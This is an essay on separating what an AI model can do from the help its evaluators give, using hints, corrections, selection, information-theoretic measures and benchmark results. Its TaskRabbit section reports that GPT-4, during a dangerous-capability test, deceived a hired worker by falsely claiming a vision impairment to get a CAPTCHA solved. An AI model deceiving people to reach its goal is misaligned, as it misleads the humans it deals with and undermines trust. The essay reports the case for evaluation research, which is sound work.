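# Separating what an AI model can do from the help its evaluator supplies

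## How an evaluator can contribute to a model's success

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The model is the trained system itself, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which takes in text and produces text in reply. It does nothing until somebody sends it input, so every test also involves an elicitor, the person, team or program that prompts and guides the model. Elicitation is the work of getting the model to show what it can do. It can involve writing prompts, supplying tools, giving guidance along the way or training the model further.

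The elicitor often contributes little to the result, as when someone pastes in an exam question and copies out the answer. But in a long task with dozens of exchanges, the elicitor makes many small choices, and through some of them can supply knowledge that the model lacked.

Suppose the task is to find out why a payroll program paid some staff twice. The elicitor knows it happened because a job scheduled for 1.30 a.m. ran twice on the night the clocks went back. That knowledge can reach the model or affect its score in at least six ways.

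- A task-specific hint is information that helps with this task and would not help with most others, such as "think about what happened at 1.30 that night". "Check your work before you answer" is a general instruction, because the elicitor could give it unchanged on every task in the test.
- Decomposition splits the task into steps, so that the model need not find the plan itself. The elicitor asks for a list of scheduled jobs, then for any that ran twice, then for an explanation. Each step is easy. Knowing that these were the steps was most of the problem.
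- A correction tells the model during the run that something is wrong. The model blames the database, and the elicitor answers "no", or more generously "no, the database is fine". Since this elicitor already knows the right answer, either reply is oracle feedback.
- Selection means choosing which output to keep, continue from or report. The elicitor collects ten explanations and passes on the one that mentions the clocks.
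- The signal to stop works even when the elicitor's messages are empty. The elicitor asks "are you sure?" after every wrong answer and moves on after the right one. Nothing in those words is about payroll, but the moment of stopping gives the answer away.
- A scaffold is the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. If the builder knew the task and added a tool that lists clock changes, the hint was in place before the test began.

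None of this requires dishonesty, or even awareness. The best-documented case of help through a stop signal involves a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 crowds in Berlin watched a horse named Hans answer arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught Hans for years and believed the horse could think. A zoologist named Schillings, who was sceptical at first, got correct answers from Hans while von Osten was away. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew the usual training signals, found no sign of deliberate help. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist on the commission, then began a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

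Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes a simple test of the horse Hans, comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. To test reading, someone held up a numeral so that only Hans could see it. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in Hans's ear without telling the other, so neither man knew the sum.

| What Hans had to do | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
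|---|---|---|
| Read a numeral | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Pick out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans's answers depended on what his questioner knew, even for single letters. Hans spelled words by tapping out each letter's row and place in a table. In one series, Pfungst knew the places of only two letters, "a" and "s", and Hans got only those two right.

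Most people got no response from the horse Hans, and at first his answers were dependable only with von Osten or Schillings. His failures could therefore have been due to tiredness or poor handling by strangers. Pfungst addressed this possibility by befriending Hans until the horse responded to him as readily as to von Osten and Schillings, then alternating trials in which he knew the answer with trials in which he did not. A tired or sulky horse would have failed at both. Skilled elicitation and leaked answers are similarly hard to distinguish in AI evaluations, because both can raise the score when a particular person asks the questions. Evaluators can tell them apart by varying what that person knows and holding everything else fixed.

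Pfungst then looked for the cue. With large blinders on, Hans got 6% of answers right when he could not see the questioner and 89% right when he could. The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, the questioner bent slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were giving Hans the answer. (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe the cue as an exhalation in *Lessons from a Chimp*, but Pfungst tested breathing and found that it made no difference.)

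Evaluators cannot leak answers they do not know. A test of an AI model can therefore use prompts from someone who has not seen the answer, or from a program that sends the same text whatever the model replies. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who retells the Hans story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, complains that AI researchers largely neglect such control experiments. Critics have also raised the Clever Hans objection against language models that improve when a person tells them to try again.

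Pfungst's records show how easily the principle fails in practice. Hans, a horse, named the right weekday for 4 dates out of 14, and it emerged that his keeper had been standing by and knew those four. They were close to the day of the test, so anybody could have worked them out on the spot. Everyone who can influence a run therefore has to be ignorant of the answers at the start and unable to work them out during it.

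An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peeped round the edge. Hans got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted the doubtful trials as blind ones would have found the horse correct about half the time, and would have wrongly concluded that it did not need to see the questioner. A model's transcript that omits a human message sent partway through has the same defect, because readers cannot tell whether the model had help.

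Blinding evaluators to the answer does not remove their expertise. A chemist who has never seen the answer to a chemistry problem can still recognise a bad step and say so. The case of Hans the horse did not reveal this limit, because his questioners had only a number to give away.

When blinding is impossible, evaluators can instead keep a complete record of their interactions with the subject. In the 1970s the psychologist Herb Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. According to Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the project looked like a success until Terrace documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers. The videos showed the trainers unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. The trainers could not have stepped back, because Nim had to interact with people to produce any signs. Summerfield and colleagues fault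 the project for never formalising how the trainers should elicit signs.

### The TaskRabbit test

OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document that describes a model's safety testing. One anecdote in it was widely reported, and both Vice and The Independent presented the model as acting alone. Joseph Cox, writing for Vice in 2023, quoted the anecdote's opening, in which "the model messages a TaskRabbit worker" to get a CAPTCHA solved. (TaskRabbit is a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and a CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.) The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment. In the headline of The Independent's *‘No, I’m not a robot’*, ChatGPT's successor tricks a worker into thinking it is human.

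The testers were ARC Evals, then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now the separate organisation METR. They later published a longer account, *The TaskRabbit example*, with a redacted transcript that lets readers distinguish fairly exactly between what the model did and what the testers did.

The evaluators, not the model, came up with the idea of paying a person to get around the CAPTCHA. In the opening prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use 2Captcha (a service that solves them for a fee), and that opening an account there required solving one. They then gave it the task of hiring a human to open the account and share the login. They also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name, a phone number and a debit card with a $250 balance. In the terms above, this help was decomposition together with several task-specific hints.

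People were also part of the scaffold. ARC Evals had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher read the model's commands, clicked and typed on its behalf, and typed back what the screen showed. The team described the researcher as "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous. Any such leniency slightly corrects the model's work, and the transcript does not record the correction.

Within this setup, the model wrote the job advertisement, offered $20, picked a worker and answered the worker's questions, and the worker opened the account. The model then tried to log in and met another CAPTCHA. It reasoned that it could delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself, which would presumably have been no better at reading images. The researcher deleted that line of reasoning and replaced it with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model continued as if it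 had written the replacement itself, asking the worker for help and sending a screenshot. The edit both corrected the model and gave it a hint when the run was about to fail.

The model told its famous lie later, and the transcript shows no human involvement in it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, then gave one.

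Summerfield and colleagues, citing an earlier analysis by Mitchell, object to the popular version of the story because the researcher, not the AI, suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. ARC Evals' account confirms both points. They add that without a public transcript nobody can tell whether the researcher also nudged the model towards lying. The redacted transcript largely indicates that the researcher did not, since the only reasoning step written by a human concerns whom to ask for help. Some doubt remains because ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its prompts. Its account also omits the number of other runs, so the effect of selection is unknown.

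The run failed, which retellings tend to omit. By the time the model submitted the worker's solution to a second CAPTCHA, the puzzle had expired, plausibly because the person operating the browser, who had helped the model succeed at another step, was so slow. The researcher stopped there because they did not want to press the worker further.

ARC Evals had stopped using this method by the time it published the account. In its later protocol, people intervene only to get past a model's refusals, never to help an agent that is stuck. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current agents operate browsers themselves.

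### Three questions and two ways to be wrong

ARC Evals helped the model because the team wanted to explore capabilities "just beyond the reach of current models". For that purpose, it makes sense to help a model past a trivial obstacle and see what happens next. The trouble began when readers took the result as an answer to a different question. At least three questions are involved, and each requires a separate account of the evaluator's help.

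A model can be said to act alone if the elicitor fixes the general instructions and the scaffold before seeing the test tasks, and nobody intervenes during the run. Some elicitation is unavoidable, because somebody has to write a prompt. Under this rule, the TaskRabbit run no longer counts as the model acting alone after the researcher's edit, and possibly not from the opening prompt onward.

When a safety team asks whether a determined criminal could get something dangerous out of a model, it wants to know what the model can do with the best available help. The evaluator can supply any help that the criminal could also get. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores AI developers' safety policies, quotes one policy that applies this standard. The developer commits to fine-tuning the model (training it further on the capability in question), optimising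 prompts and connecting whatever tools raise performance, with effort scaled to the resources of the actors it is worried about. The review scores this commitment 75% and raises the question of what resources the developer assumes those actors have. That is a fair complaint, since the measurement depends on that assumption. A hint from somebody who already knows the answer still spoils the test, unless the criminal would know it as well.

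How well a given kind of user performs with the model depends on the user's skill as well as the model's. Users can do worse than the model alone if they overrule its correct answers. An expert's session with the model is poor evidence of how novices would perform with it. Randomised uplift trials measure user performance directly, by recruiting people of the relevant kind and comparing those who have the model with those who do not.

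Mixing up these questions leads to two opposite errors. One is to credit the model with the person's knowledge, as Hans's admirers did with the horse. The other is under-elicitation, which means testing a model so poorly that its score falls well below what it can do. A vague prompt, a missing tool or a clumsy scaffold is enough to cause this.

The second error is harder to rule out. One success without help shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes, but a failure may only show that the evaluator did not find the right way to elicit the capability. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes the capabilities evaluators have observed as an inner region that better elicitation enlarges. The true limit lies somewhere between that region and an outer bound, and the paper proposes reporting the gap between the region and the bound. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*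 (2025), a research agenda from an international group of AI scientists, acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It calls for efficient ways to infer capabilities that are rare or suppressed and that laboratories may struggle to elicit.

Reducing the risk of overestimating a model's abilities tends to increase the risk of underestimating them, and vice versa. ARC Evals' later rule prevents anyone from mistaking a researcher's idea for the model's. But an agent now fails if something trivial stops it, such as a misnamed form field, and its score doesn't show how close it came to succeeding.

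## Measuring help in theory: bits, shares and joint effects

An evaluator can measure help instead of forbidding it. One unit for this is the bit, which comes from information theory, the field the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Three yes-or-no answers can single out one of 8 equally likely options, so naming that option takes 3 bits. Naming one of N such options takes log₂ N bits.

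That figure is a maximum, because a predictable choice conveys less. If a fair N-sided die replaced the person choosing, it would match the person's choice in one run out of N on average, so runs with the die would succeed at least 1/N as often as runs with the person. However much the person knows, one choice among N options can therefore raise the success rate over random choice by at most a factor of N. This limit also applies to wordless signals. Someone who stops a count at one of 16 places, as the questioners of Hans the horse did, conveys at most 4 bits.

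*Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, applies this arithmetic to an illustration from the image generator Midjourney. The essay allows up to 20 bits for a prompt of about 40 characters, since English is predictable enough to carry less than half a bit per character. It adds at most 20 bits for repeatedly picking the best of four images, 9 for a style reference, about 3 for final edits, and 13 for the 9,000 ratings that had tuned the generator to the user's taste. The total is under 65 bits. The 13 looks like a mistake, because it is the maximum for picking one item out of 9,000, whereas 9,000 separate yes-or-no ratings could carry up to 9,000 bits. Counting bits requires listing what the person could have done instead, and that list is easy to get wrong.

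### Five choices among eight

Suppose a model is working through a long proof, and at five points a person picks the one right continuation out of 8. Each choice conveys at most 3 bits, so the five together convey at most 15 bits.

The model needed less help than that. Without help, it would have chosen correctly half the time at each point, so its chance of getting through all five was (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. With the person's help it always gets through. The help therefore multiplied its chance of success by 32, which is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Choosing by die roll would succeed only once in 8⁵ = 32,768 runs, so it would take 15 bits of help to succeed every time, and the model's own judgement accounts for the other 10.

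The general formula for the value of help is log₂(P₁/P₀), where P₁ is the probability of success with the help and P₀ the probability without it. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, call the same measure "active information" and use it for how much knowledge of a problem somebody has built into a search algorithm. Their usual baseline is a blind search in which every outcome is equally likely. With that baseline, the help in the proof example would score 15 bits, and the person would get credit for everything the model knew. In an AI evaluation, P₀ therefore has to be measured on the same model, with the same scaffold and general instructions but without the hint.

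The ceiling is lower if the 8 continuations are random samples from the model itself, several of which may be right. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how far choosing the best of n samples can shift a model's outputs. The paper measures the shift by the average logarithm of how much likelier the selection makes each output. This shift is at most log n − (n−1)/n in natural logarithms, or about 1.7 bits for 8 samples. If half the model's samples are right, the shift stays below 1 bit no matter how many samples the person inspects, because a second right sample adds nothing to the first.

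### Why the length of a hint misleads

The payroll program paid some staff twice on the night the clocks went back. Suppose a model finds the cause in 1 run out of 1,000 by itself, and in half of its runs once the elicitor mentions clocks. That one word multiplies its chances by 500, which is about 9 bits of help. Two pages restating the task might not change its chances.

Shannon's theory does not explain this well. The program and its records already determine the answer, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the word "clocks". *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power, and under this definition computation can create information. The standard example is encryption. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a model that learns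 to translate English sentences into French. Encrypting the English makes its information unusable to the model, and decrypting it makes the information usable again. Similarly, a hint can supply the result of computation that the model could not have done in the time it had. The usable information in an input is the model's uncertainty about the answer without the input, minus its uncertainty with it. In a single case this value can be negative, which means the model would have done better to ignore the input.

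In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest hint that lets a model solve competition mathematics problems. They cut solutions by Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length, into episodes. They then gave the first few episodes to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a related model that answers more briefly, adding one episode at a time. When a partial hint was enough, it contained on average about a quarter of the episodes and an eighth of the text. On 68–75% of the problems, success at one hint length did not guarantee success at the next. Fan and colleagues conclude that a few pivotal steps matter more than length and that extra steps can distract the model. Some of the variation may be chance, since a model that solves a problem half the time will also succeed on some runs and fail on others.

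A hint's value also depends on how well the model does without it. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), correct hints raised accuracy most on the datasets where models did worst unaided. Hints written as equations were no more useful than hints given plainly.

With made-up figures, the three measures compare as follows.

| Help | Length | Ceiling on the choice | Success without and with help | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
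| Picking one of 8 continuations, five times | 5 digits | 15 bits | 1/32, then 1 | 5 bits |
| "Clocks", out of 50,000 possible words | 1 word | 15.6 bits | 1/1,000, then 1/2 | 9 bits |
| Two pages restating the task | 1,000 words | over 1,000 bits | 1/1,000 both times | 0 bits |
| "No", to a model that gets a yes-or-no question wrong 99 times in 100 | 1 word | 1 bit | 1/100, then 1 | 6.6 bits |

The value in the last row is higher than the ceiling because the two have different baselines. The ceiling compares the person with a coin flip, which would have been right half the time. The value compares the person with the model alone, which was confidently wrong and did far worse than a coin flip, so a single "no" improved its result a great deal. Allowing only one-bit corrections therefore doesn't limit the evaluator's help to one bit's worth of success.

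Of the three measures, only the change in success probability bears on what the model could do, but estimating it can take many runs. If a model fails all of 100 unaided runs, its true success rate is probably below 3%. A hint that then makes success certain is worth at least 5 bits, and the data put no upper limit on its value. Under-elicitation also inflates a hint's measured value. If a better general instruction would have raised the payroll model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, "clocks" was worth about 2 bits and the poor baseline prompt accounted for the other 7. A rise from 1% to 2% also counts as one bit, the same as a rise from 50% to 100%, so evaluators should report the success rates with and without the hint alongside the bits.

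A model's own confidence can't substitute for the log-probability of the right answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives a small counterexample. A model starts evenly split between two answers, and its next reasoning step leaves it, at random, 90% sure of one or 90% sure of the other. The model becomes more certain either way, but the log-probability of the right answer falls by 0.74 bits on average, because a drop from 50% to 10% changes the log-probability more than a rise from 50% to 90%.

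A high value can be a clue to what the elicitor knew. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves that at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of all possible search strategies gain b bits or more on a given problem, so somebody choosing a strategy blindly has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of gaining 10 bits or more. An elicitor whose first hint is worth 10 bits probably knew something about the answer. However, the theorem covers all possible strategies and measures gains against blind search. Models trained to follow instructions respond far from randomly to sensible prompts, so an ordinary general instruction may be worth several bits without revealing anything about the answer.

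Another way to measure help is to compare the finished text with what the person typed. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) calculate how improbable a text is for a model, in bits, first with no prompt and then given the person's input. If the input cuts the figure from 1,000 bits to 200, the human share is 80%. Human annotators who compared pairs of texts agreed with the measure's ranking 96% of the time, although the pairs left out close calls.

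This measure suits questions of authorship better than tests of capability. An elicitor who pastes in ten pages of faulty code will be credited with a high share of the corrected program, even if the model found the fault. The word "clocks" would add almost nothing to the elicitor's share. Xie and colleagues leave the effectiveness of prompting for future work, and they caution that selecting and editing outputs may also be a significant human contribution.

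### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

Further training raises a harder version of the same problem. A model that passes a test after fine-tuning may have had the ability all along, or it may have learned it from the training examples, and the final score can be the same in both cases. The difference matters to a safety team because someone with few resources could draw out an ability the model already had.

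Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose separating the two cases by counting the bits a model absorbs from its training data. They explain the count with a story about Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on a training procedure. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers.

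1. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. If the model gave that answer probability p, the message takes log₂(1/p) bits, so expected answers are cheap and surprising ones expensive.
2. Alice and Bob both train their copies on the answer. The copies still match, and Alice codes the next answer with the updated predictions.
3. After n answers, they add up all the bits that Alice has sent.
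4. They test the final model on fresh questions of the same kind, work out the average cost of an answer, and multiply it by n.
5. They subtract the result of step 4 from the total in step 3. The difference is the excess description length.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and two models that both start by guessing, at 1 bit per answer, and end at 0.1 bits. At 0.1 bits throughout, the answers would take 10 bits. One model reaches that rate after five answers, so Alice sends 5 bits for those and 9.5 for the remaining 95, an excess of 14.5 − 10 = 4.5 bits. The other improves slowly and averages 0.6 bits per answer, an excess of 60 − 10 = 50 bits. It seems that the first model only had to work out what the test required, while the second had to learn the subject.

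Random answers provide a useful check. No model can learn to predict them, so new answers take as many bits to encode at the end of training as at the start, and the excess is about zero however long training lasts.

Donoway and colleagues also look at how the excess per example changes as the training set grows. When training draws out an existing ability, each additional example adds less. When it teaches a new one, the excess per example may rise at first, because the model needs several pieces of knowledge before any of them helps. Donoway and colleagues report supporting evidence from companion experiments on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models. When a model was first taught a skill such as multiplication, training on a later task that relied on that skill looked like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

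The method sets no threshold, in bits, between elicitation and teaching. The result also depends on the training procedure, and a badly chosen one could make a latent ability seem to require many bits, which is again under-elicitation. Answer formats can also distort the result, because a model takes in some bits just by learning to begin with "The answer is". Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

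The analysis covers supervised fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, whereas a prompt does not. The nearest equivalent for prompting would be a prompt made of worked examples. An evaluator could add the examples one at a time, record how many bits the model needs to encode each answer before adding it, and then test the full prompt on fresh tasks. This would require a family of similar tasks with known answers, access to the probabilities the model gives those answers, and a fixed rule for building the prompt in place of the training procedure. A hint written for one problem fits this scheme badly, because its author had that problem in view and there may be no fresh problems of the same kind to test it on.

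### Dividing the credit

When a model gets several kinds of help, the value of each depends on the order in which the evaluator adds them. If either of two hints would have been enough, whichever comes first gets all the credit. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution that works for dividing the gains from any kind of cooperation. His method averages what each contributor adds across every possible order.

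Suppose a person alone solves a task with probability 0.1, the model alone with probability 0.3, and the two together with probability 0.8.

| Order | Person adds | Model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person first, then model | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Model first, then person | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The shares add up to 0.8. The pair scores 0.4 more than the two separate scores combined, so each share can also be calculated as the contributor's own score plus half of that surplus.

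Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, restate four conditions for sharing credit. The shares must add up to the whole; a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing; interchangeable contributors get equal shares; and the shares for two results combined are the sums of the shares for each. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. They prove that the conditions also prevent credit from depending on other ways somebody could have reached the same result.

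This restriction matters to an evaluator. The elicitor's hint about clocks may have led the model to the payroll fault, even though the model would often have found the fault unaided by reading the scheduler's log. An evaluator who wants the elicitor's share to be smaller for that reason has to account for this in the figures, by letting the model take any route in the model-alone condition. Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that fair shares can create bad incentives. A person who gets full credit for a poor result, but none for a good result that relies on others' work, will prefer the poor one.

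The rule is least informative in the cases that people argue about most. If the person and the model always succeed together but never alone, the surplus is the entire score, and the rule gives each of them 0.5 whatever they did. An elicitor who supplied the decisive idea gets half. So does one who only pasted in the question, if "model alone" means a model with no input. Giving the model the question and the general instructions in the model-alone condition fixes the second case. If the model then scores as well as the pair did, and the person would have scored 0 alone, the person's share is 0. This doesn't fix the first case, where the equal split still doesn't show who contributed what.

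The number of combinations to test is a further obstacle, because it doubles with each additional contributor. To give separate shares to the model and to all six forms of help in the payroll example, an evaluator would need to test 128 conditions.

### Separating overlap from joint effects

When a person and a model could each have solved the task alone, the Shapley value again gives each 0.5, the same as when neither could have solved it alone. It therefore doesn't distinguish duplicated work from complete dependence on each other. Information decomposition does. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should use it whenever they describe a human-AI team as more than the sum of its parts.

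The method divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into four amounts: information unique to the person, information unique to the model, redundant information available from either, and synergistic information available only from the two together. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is set by its own fair coin flip. The person can see one switch and the model the other. Each alone can only guess whether the alarm is sounding, but together they can be certain, so the full bit is synergistic. If both could hear the alarm, the full bit would be redundant.

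An evaluator can measure how much information about the outcome comes from the person, from the model, and from the two together. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so the evaluator must also define redundancy. A common definition sets it equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. For example, the person's input might carry 0.3 bits about the outcome, the model's 0.5, and the two together 0.9.

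| | Redundancy set at the smaller amount | Redundancy set at 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unique to the person | 0 | 0.2 |
| Unique to the model | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Synergistic | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both columns use the same data, but one has twice as much synergy as the other. The common definition gives the largest possible redundancy, and because synergy rises with redundancy, it also gives the largest synergy. It leaves the weaker source with no unique contribution. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no definition is best in every setting.

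Riedl and Rosas's main human example reinterprets an earlier study of people answering questions alone and with an AI. That study used an item response model, a statistical model that estimates people's abilities from their answers to questions of varying difficulty. To avoid most of the dependence on definitions, Riedl and Rosas look for cases in which the three amounts other than synergy should be close to zero. On questions that the AI could not solve alone, its answers carried almost no information about the right one, which leaves little room for redundancy or for a contribution unique to the AI. People still did better with the AI than without it. They also corrected wrong solo answers more often on the hardest questions (31–38%) than on the easiest (17–19%), and their own knowledge could explain little on hard questions. Riedl and Rosas attribute what remains to synergy.

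This is reasonable evidence that people gained something from working with the AI beyond copying its answers. It is weaker evidence that the AI contributed nothing by itself, because an AI that gets the final answer wrong may still have written down the formula the person needed. Its full reply would then contain information that its final answer did not.

Riedl and Rosas also consider whether the AI was only drawing out knowledge that people already had. They reply that this would be synergy by definition, because the knowledge appeared only when the person and the AI worked together. By the same reasoning, a prompt that draws out a model's latent ability and one that supplies half of the solution both count as synergy, so an evaluator cannot use the decomposition to distinguish them.

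The choice of sources matters as much as the definition of redundancy. The person's source should be the messages the elicitor sent. If it were everything the elicitor knows, an elicitor who knew the answer would account for all the information, leaving no unique or synergistic part for the model, even if the elicitor sent no messages. A model that always picks the wrong one of two answers gives a full bit about the right one, so information is not the same as accuracy. The complete calculation becomes intractable with six or more sources. Every amount is an average over many cases with varying inputs and outcomes, so the method cannot divide the credit for a single success.

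## Experiments that vary hints and decomposition

To measure directly how much more often a model succeeds with help than without it, an evaluator can fix the model, the scaffold and the tasks, write the hints in advance, and run every task at several levels of help. This produces a curve of success rate against level of help instead of a single score. Two models that both score zero unaided can have very different curves, because one may succeed after a small hint while the other fails even when given most of the solution.

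Educational psychologists call their version of this design dynamic assessment. In the 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that what a child can do with help is as informative as what the child can do alone. In the 1980s the American psychologists Ann Brown and Joseph Campione used that idea to score children by how many prompts they needed to reach the answer, with the tester giving a fixed series of prompts from vague to explicit. AI evaluators have an advantage over these testers because they can start a model afresh at every level of help, whereas a child who has heard a prompt can't then try the problem without it.

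### Reproducing the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Each record improves on the previous record's code, and all the code is public. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns pairs of consecutive records into 19 tasks. An AI agent (a model in a scaffold) receives the training script behind one record and tries to match the speed of the next.

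The hints describe what the human record-holder changed. They come in three formats: pseudocode, a plain-language description and a miniature research paper. The model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the first drafts, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Agents worked with no hint, with one hint, or with two or three combined. Their score is the fraction of the human speed-up that they recovered:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

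If the old record is 300 seconds, the new one is 200 and the agent's time is 260, the agent has recovered 40% of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues tested four models in five scaffolds and repeated each configuration three times, for a total of 6,840 runs.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The next table gives the averages with hints for the scaffold that did best overall.

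| Hint supplied | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 43% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| Plain description | 17% | 7% | 16% | 14% |
| Miniature paper | 25% | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Pseudocode and description | 37% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| All three | 46% | 41% | 26% | 20% |

Zhao and colleagues number the formats as levels 1 to 3, but a higher level isn't always more helpful. For OpenAI's o3-mini, level 1 (pseudocode) was easily the most useful. Adding the plain description to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score by 6 points in this scaffold and 13 in another.

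DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that R1 tried to make the complicated change the hint described and broke the program. Without a hint, it often left the code almost unchanged, which was safer. But with all three hints, R1 nearly caught up with o3-mini, so its failures with one hint were poor evidence that it couldn't make the changes.

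More documentation did not help either. One record relied on FlexAttention, a software module that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues pasted in an explanation with examples, o3-mini's recovery on that record fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

The benchmark also contains help that isn't labelled as a hint. Every task starts from a human's working script, so an agent that failed on one record gets a clean start on the next. Zhao and colleagues removed this help in a separate experiment, in which o3-mini had all three hints but had to build on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second (compared with 60% when it started from the human script), and none of the third. An evaluator who gives an agent working code between stages is therefore making a large correction, even without giving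 a hint.

### What newer models have done

All four of those models are old. Later results come from other versions of the speedrun and include no graded hints, so they show how much unaided performance has changed but not how performance varies with the level of hint for newer models.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of runs on a track that counts training steps instead of seconds. Agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a later, larger comparison of 18 models. Agents started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim at the time was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and the weakest model to set a valid record closed 7%.

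The agents got little help in these runs. They all received the same rulebook and the same opening message, which the program repeated when an agent got stuck. They also knew that a better method existed, which is a small hint. Prime Intellect cut off internet access, partly because it suspected that agents in its earlier runs had paid too much attention to published attempts by others. For most models, it started at least three runs and continued the best one after 24 hours if it looked promising, so the figures favour each model's better runs.

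None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. The components that worked all resemble published ones, which may have been described in a model's training data, and experimenters cannot completely remove that kind of hint.

The public leaderboard is harder to interpret. METR (2026) went through the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 and found four that credit an AI agent alongside a human. One is by Aster, a system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds of revision, according to *Aster* (2026). METR rates all four contributions as fairly shallow, though not noticeably shallower than recent human ones. It can't tell how closely people directed the agents or how many attempts failed first, so nobody can place these records on a curve of performance against help. METR still finds the records useful as a comparison, because if its own agents do worse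 than the public ones, it may be under-eliciting them.

### When the answer makes the score worse

Models other than R1 also have trouble with hints. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets agents 20 research tasks taken from published papers on language models. On each task, a baseline method scores near 0 and the source paper's solution scores near 80. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 received a hint containing the true solution immediately after the task description. Wu and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher who followed the hint would get about 80% of the score.

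| Type of task | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Loss design | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Reward design | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Scaffold construction | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what made each type of task hard. In loss and reward design, where the agent has to devise a formula that steers a model's training, finding the idea was a large part of the work, and the hint supplied that idea. In the data tasks, Sonnet 4 could already get a decent score with a simple method. When given the solution, it tried to copy a more demanding method and made small coding errors that ruined the result. The explanation is plausible, but with 20 tasks across six types, there are only three or four per type, and the averages come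 without error ranges.

Roig (2025), who works for the software company Kamiwaza AI, describes a benchmark of office tasks in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*. One task asked models to retrieve facts from a company database. After examining how two models failed, Roig wrote an easier version that told the model to inspect the database's structure first and gave a confusing column a clearer name. The average score across all models rose from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30, and one small model, Qwen3 4B, went from about 1 to 26.

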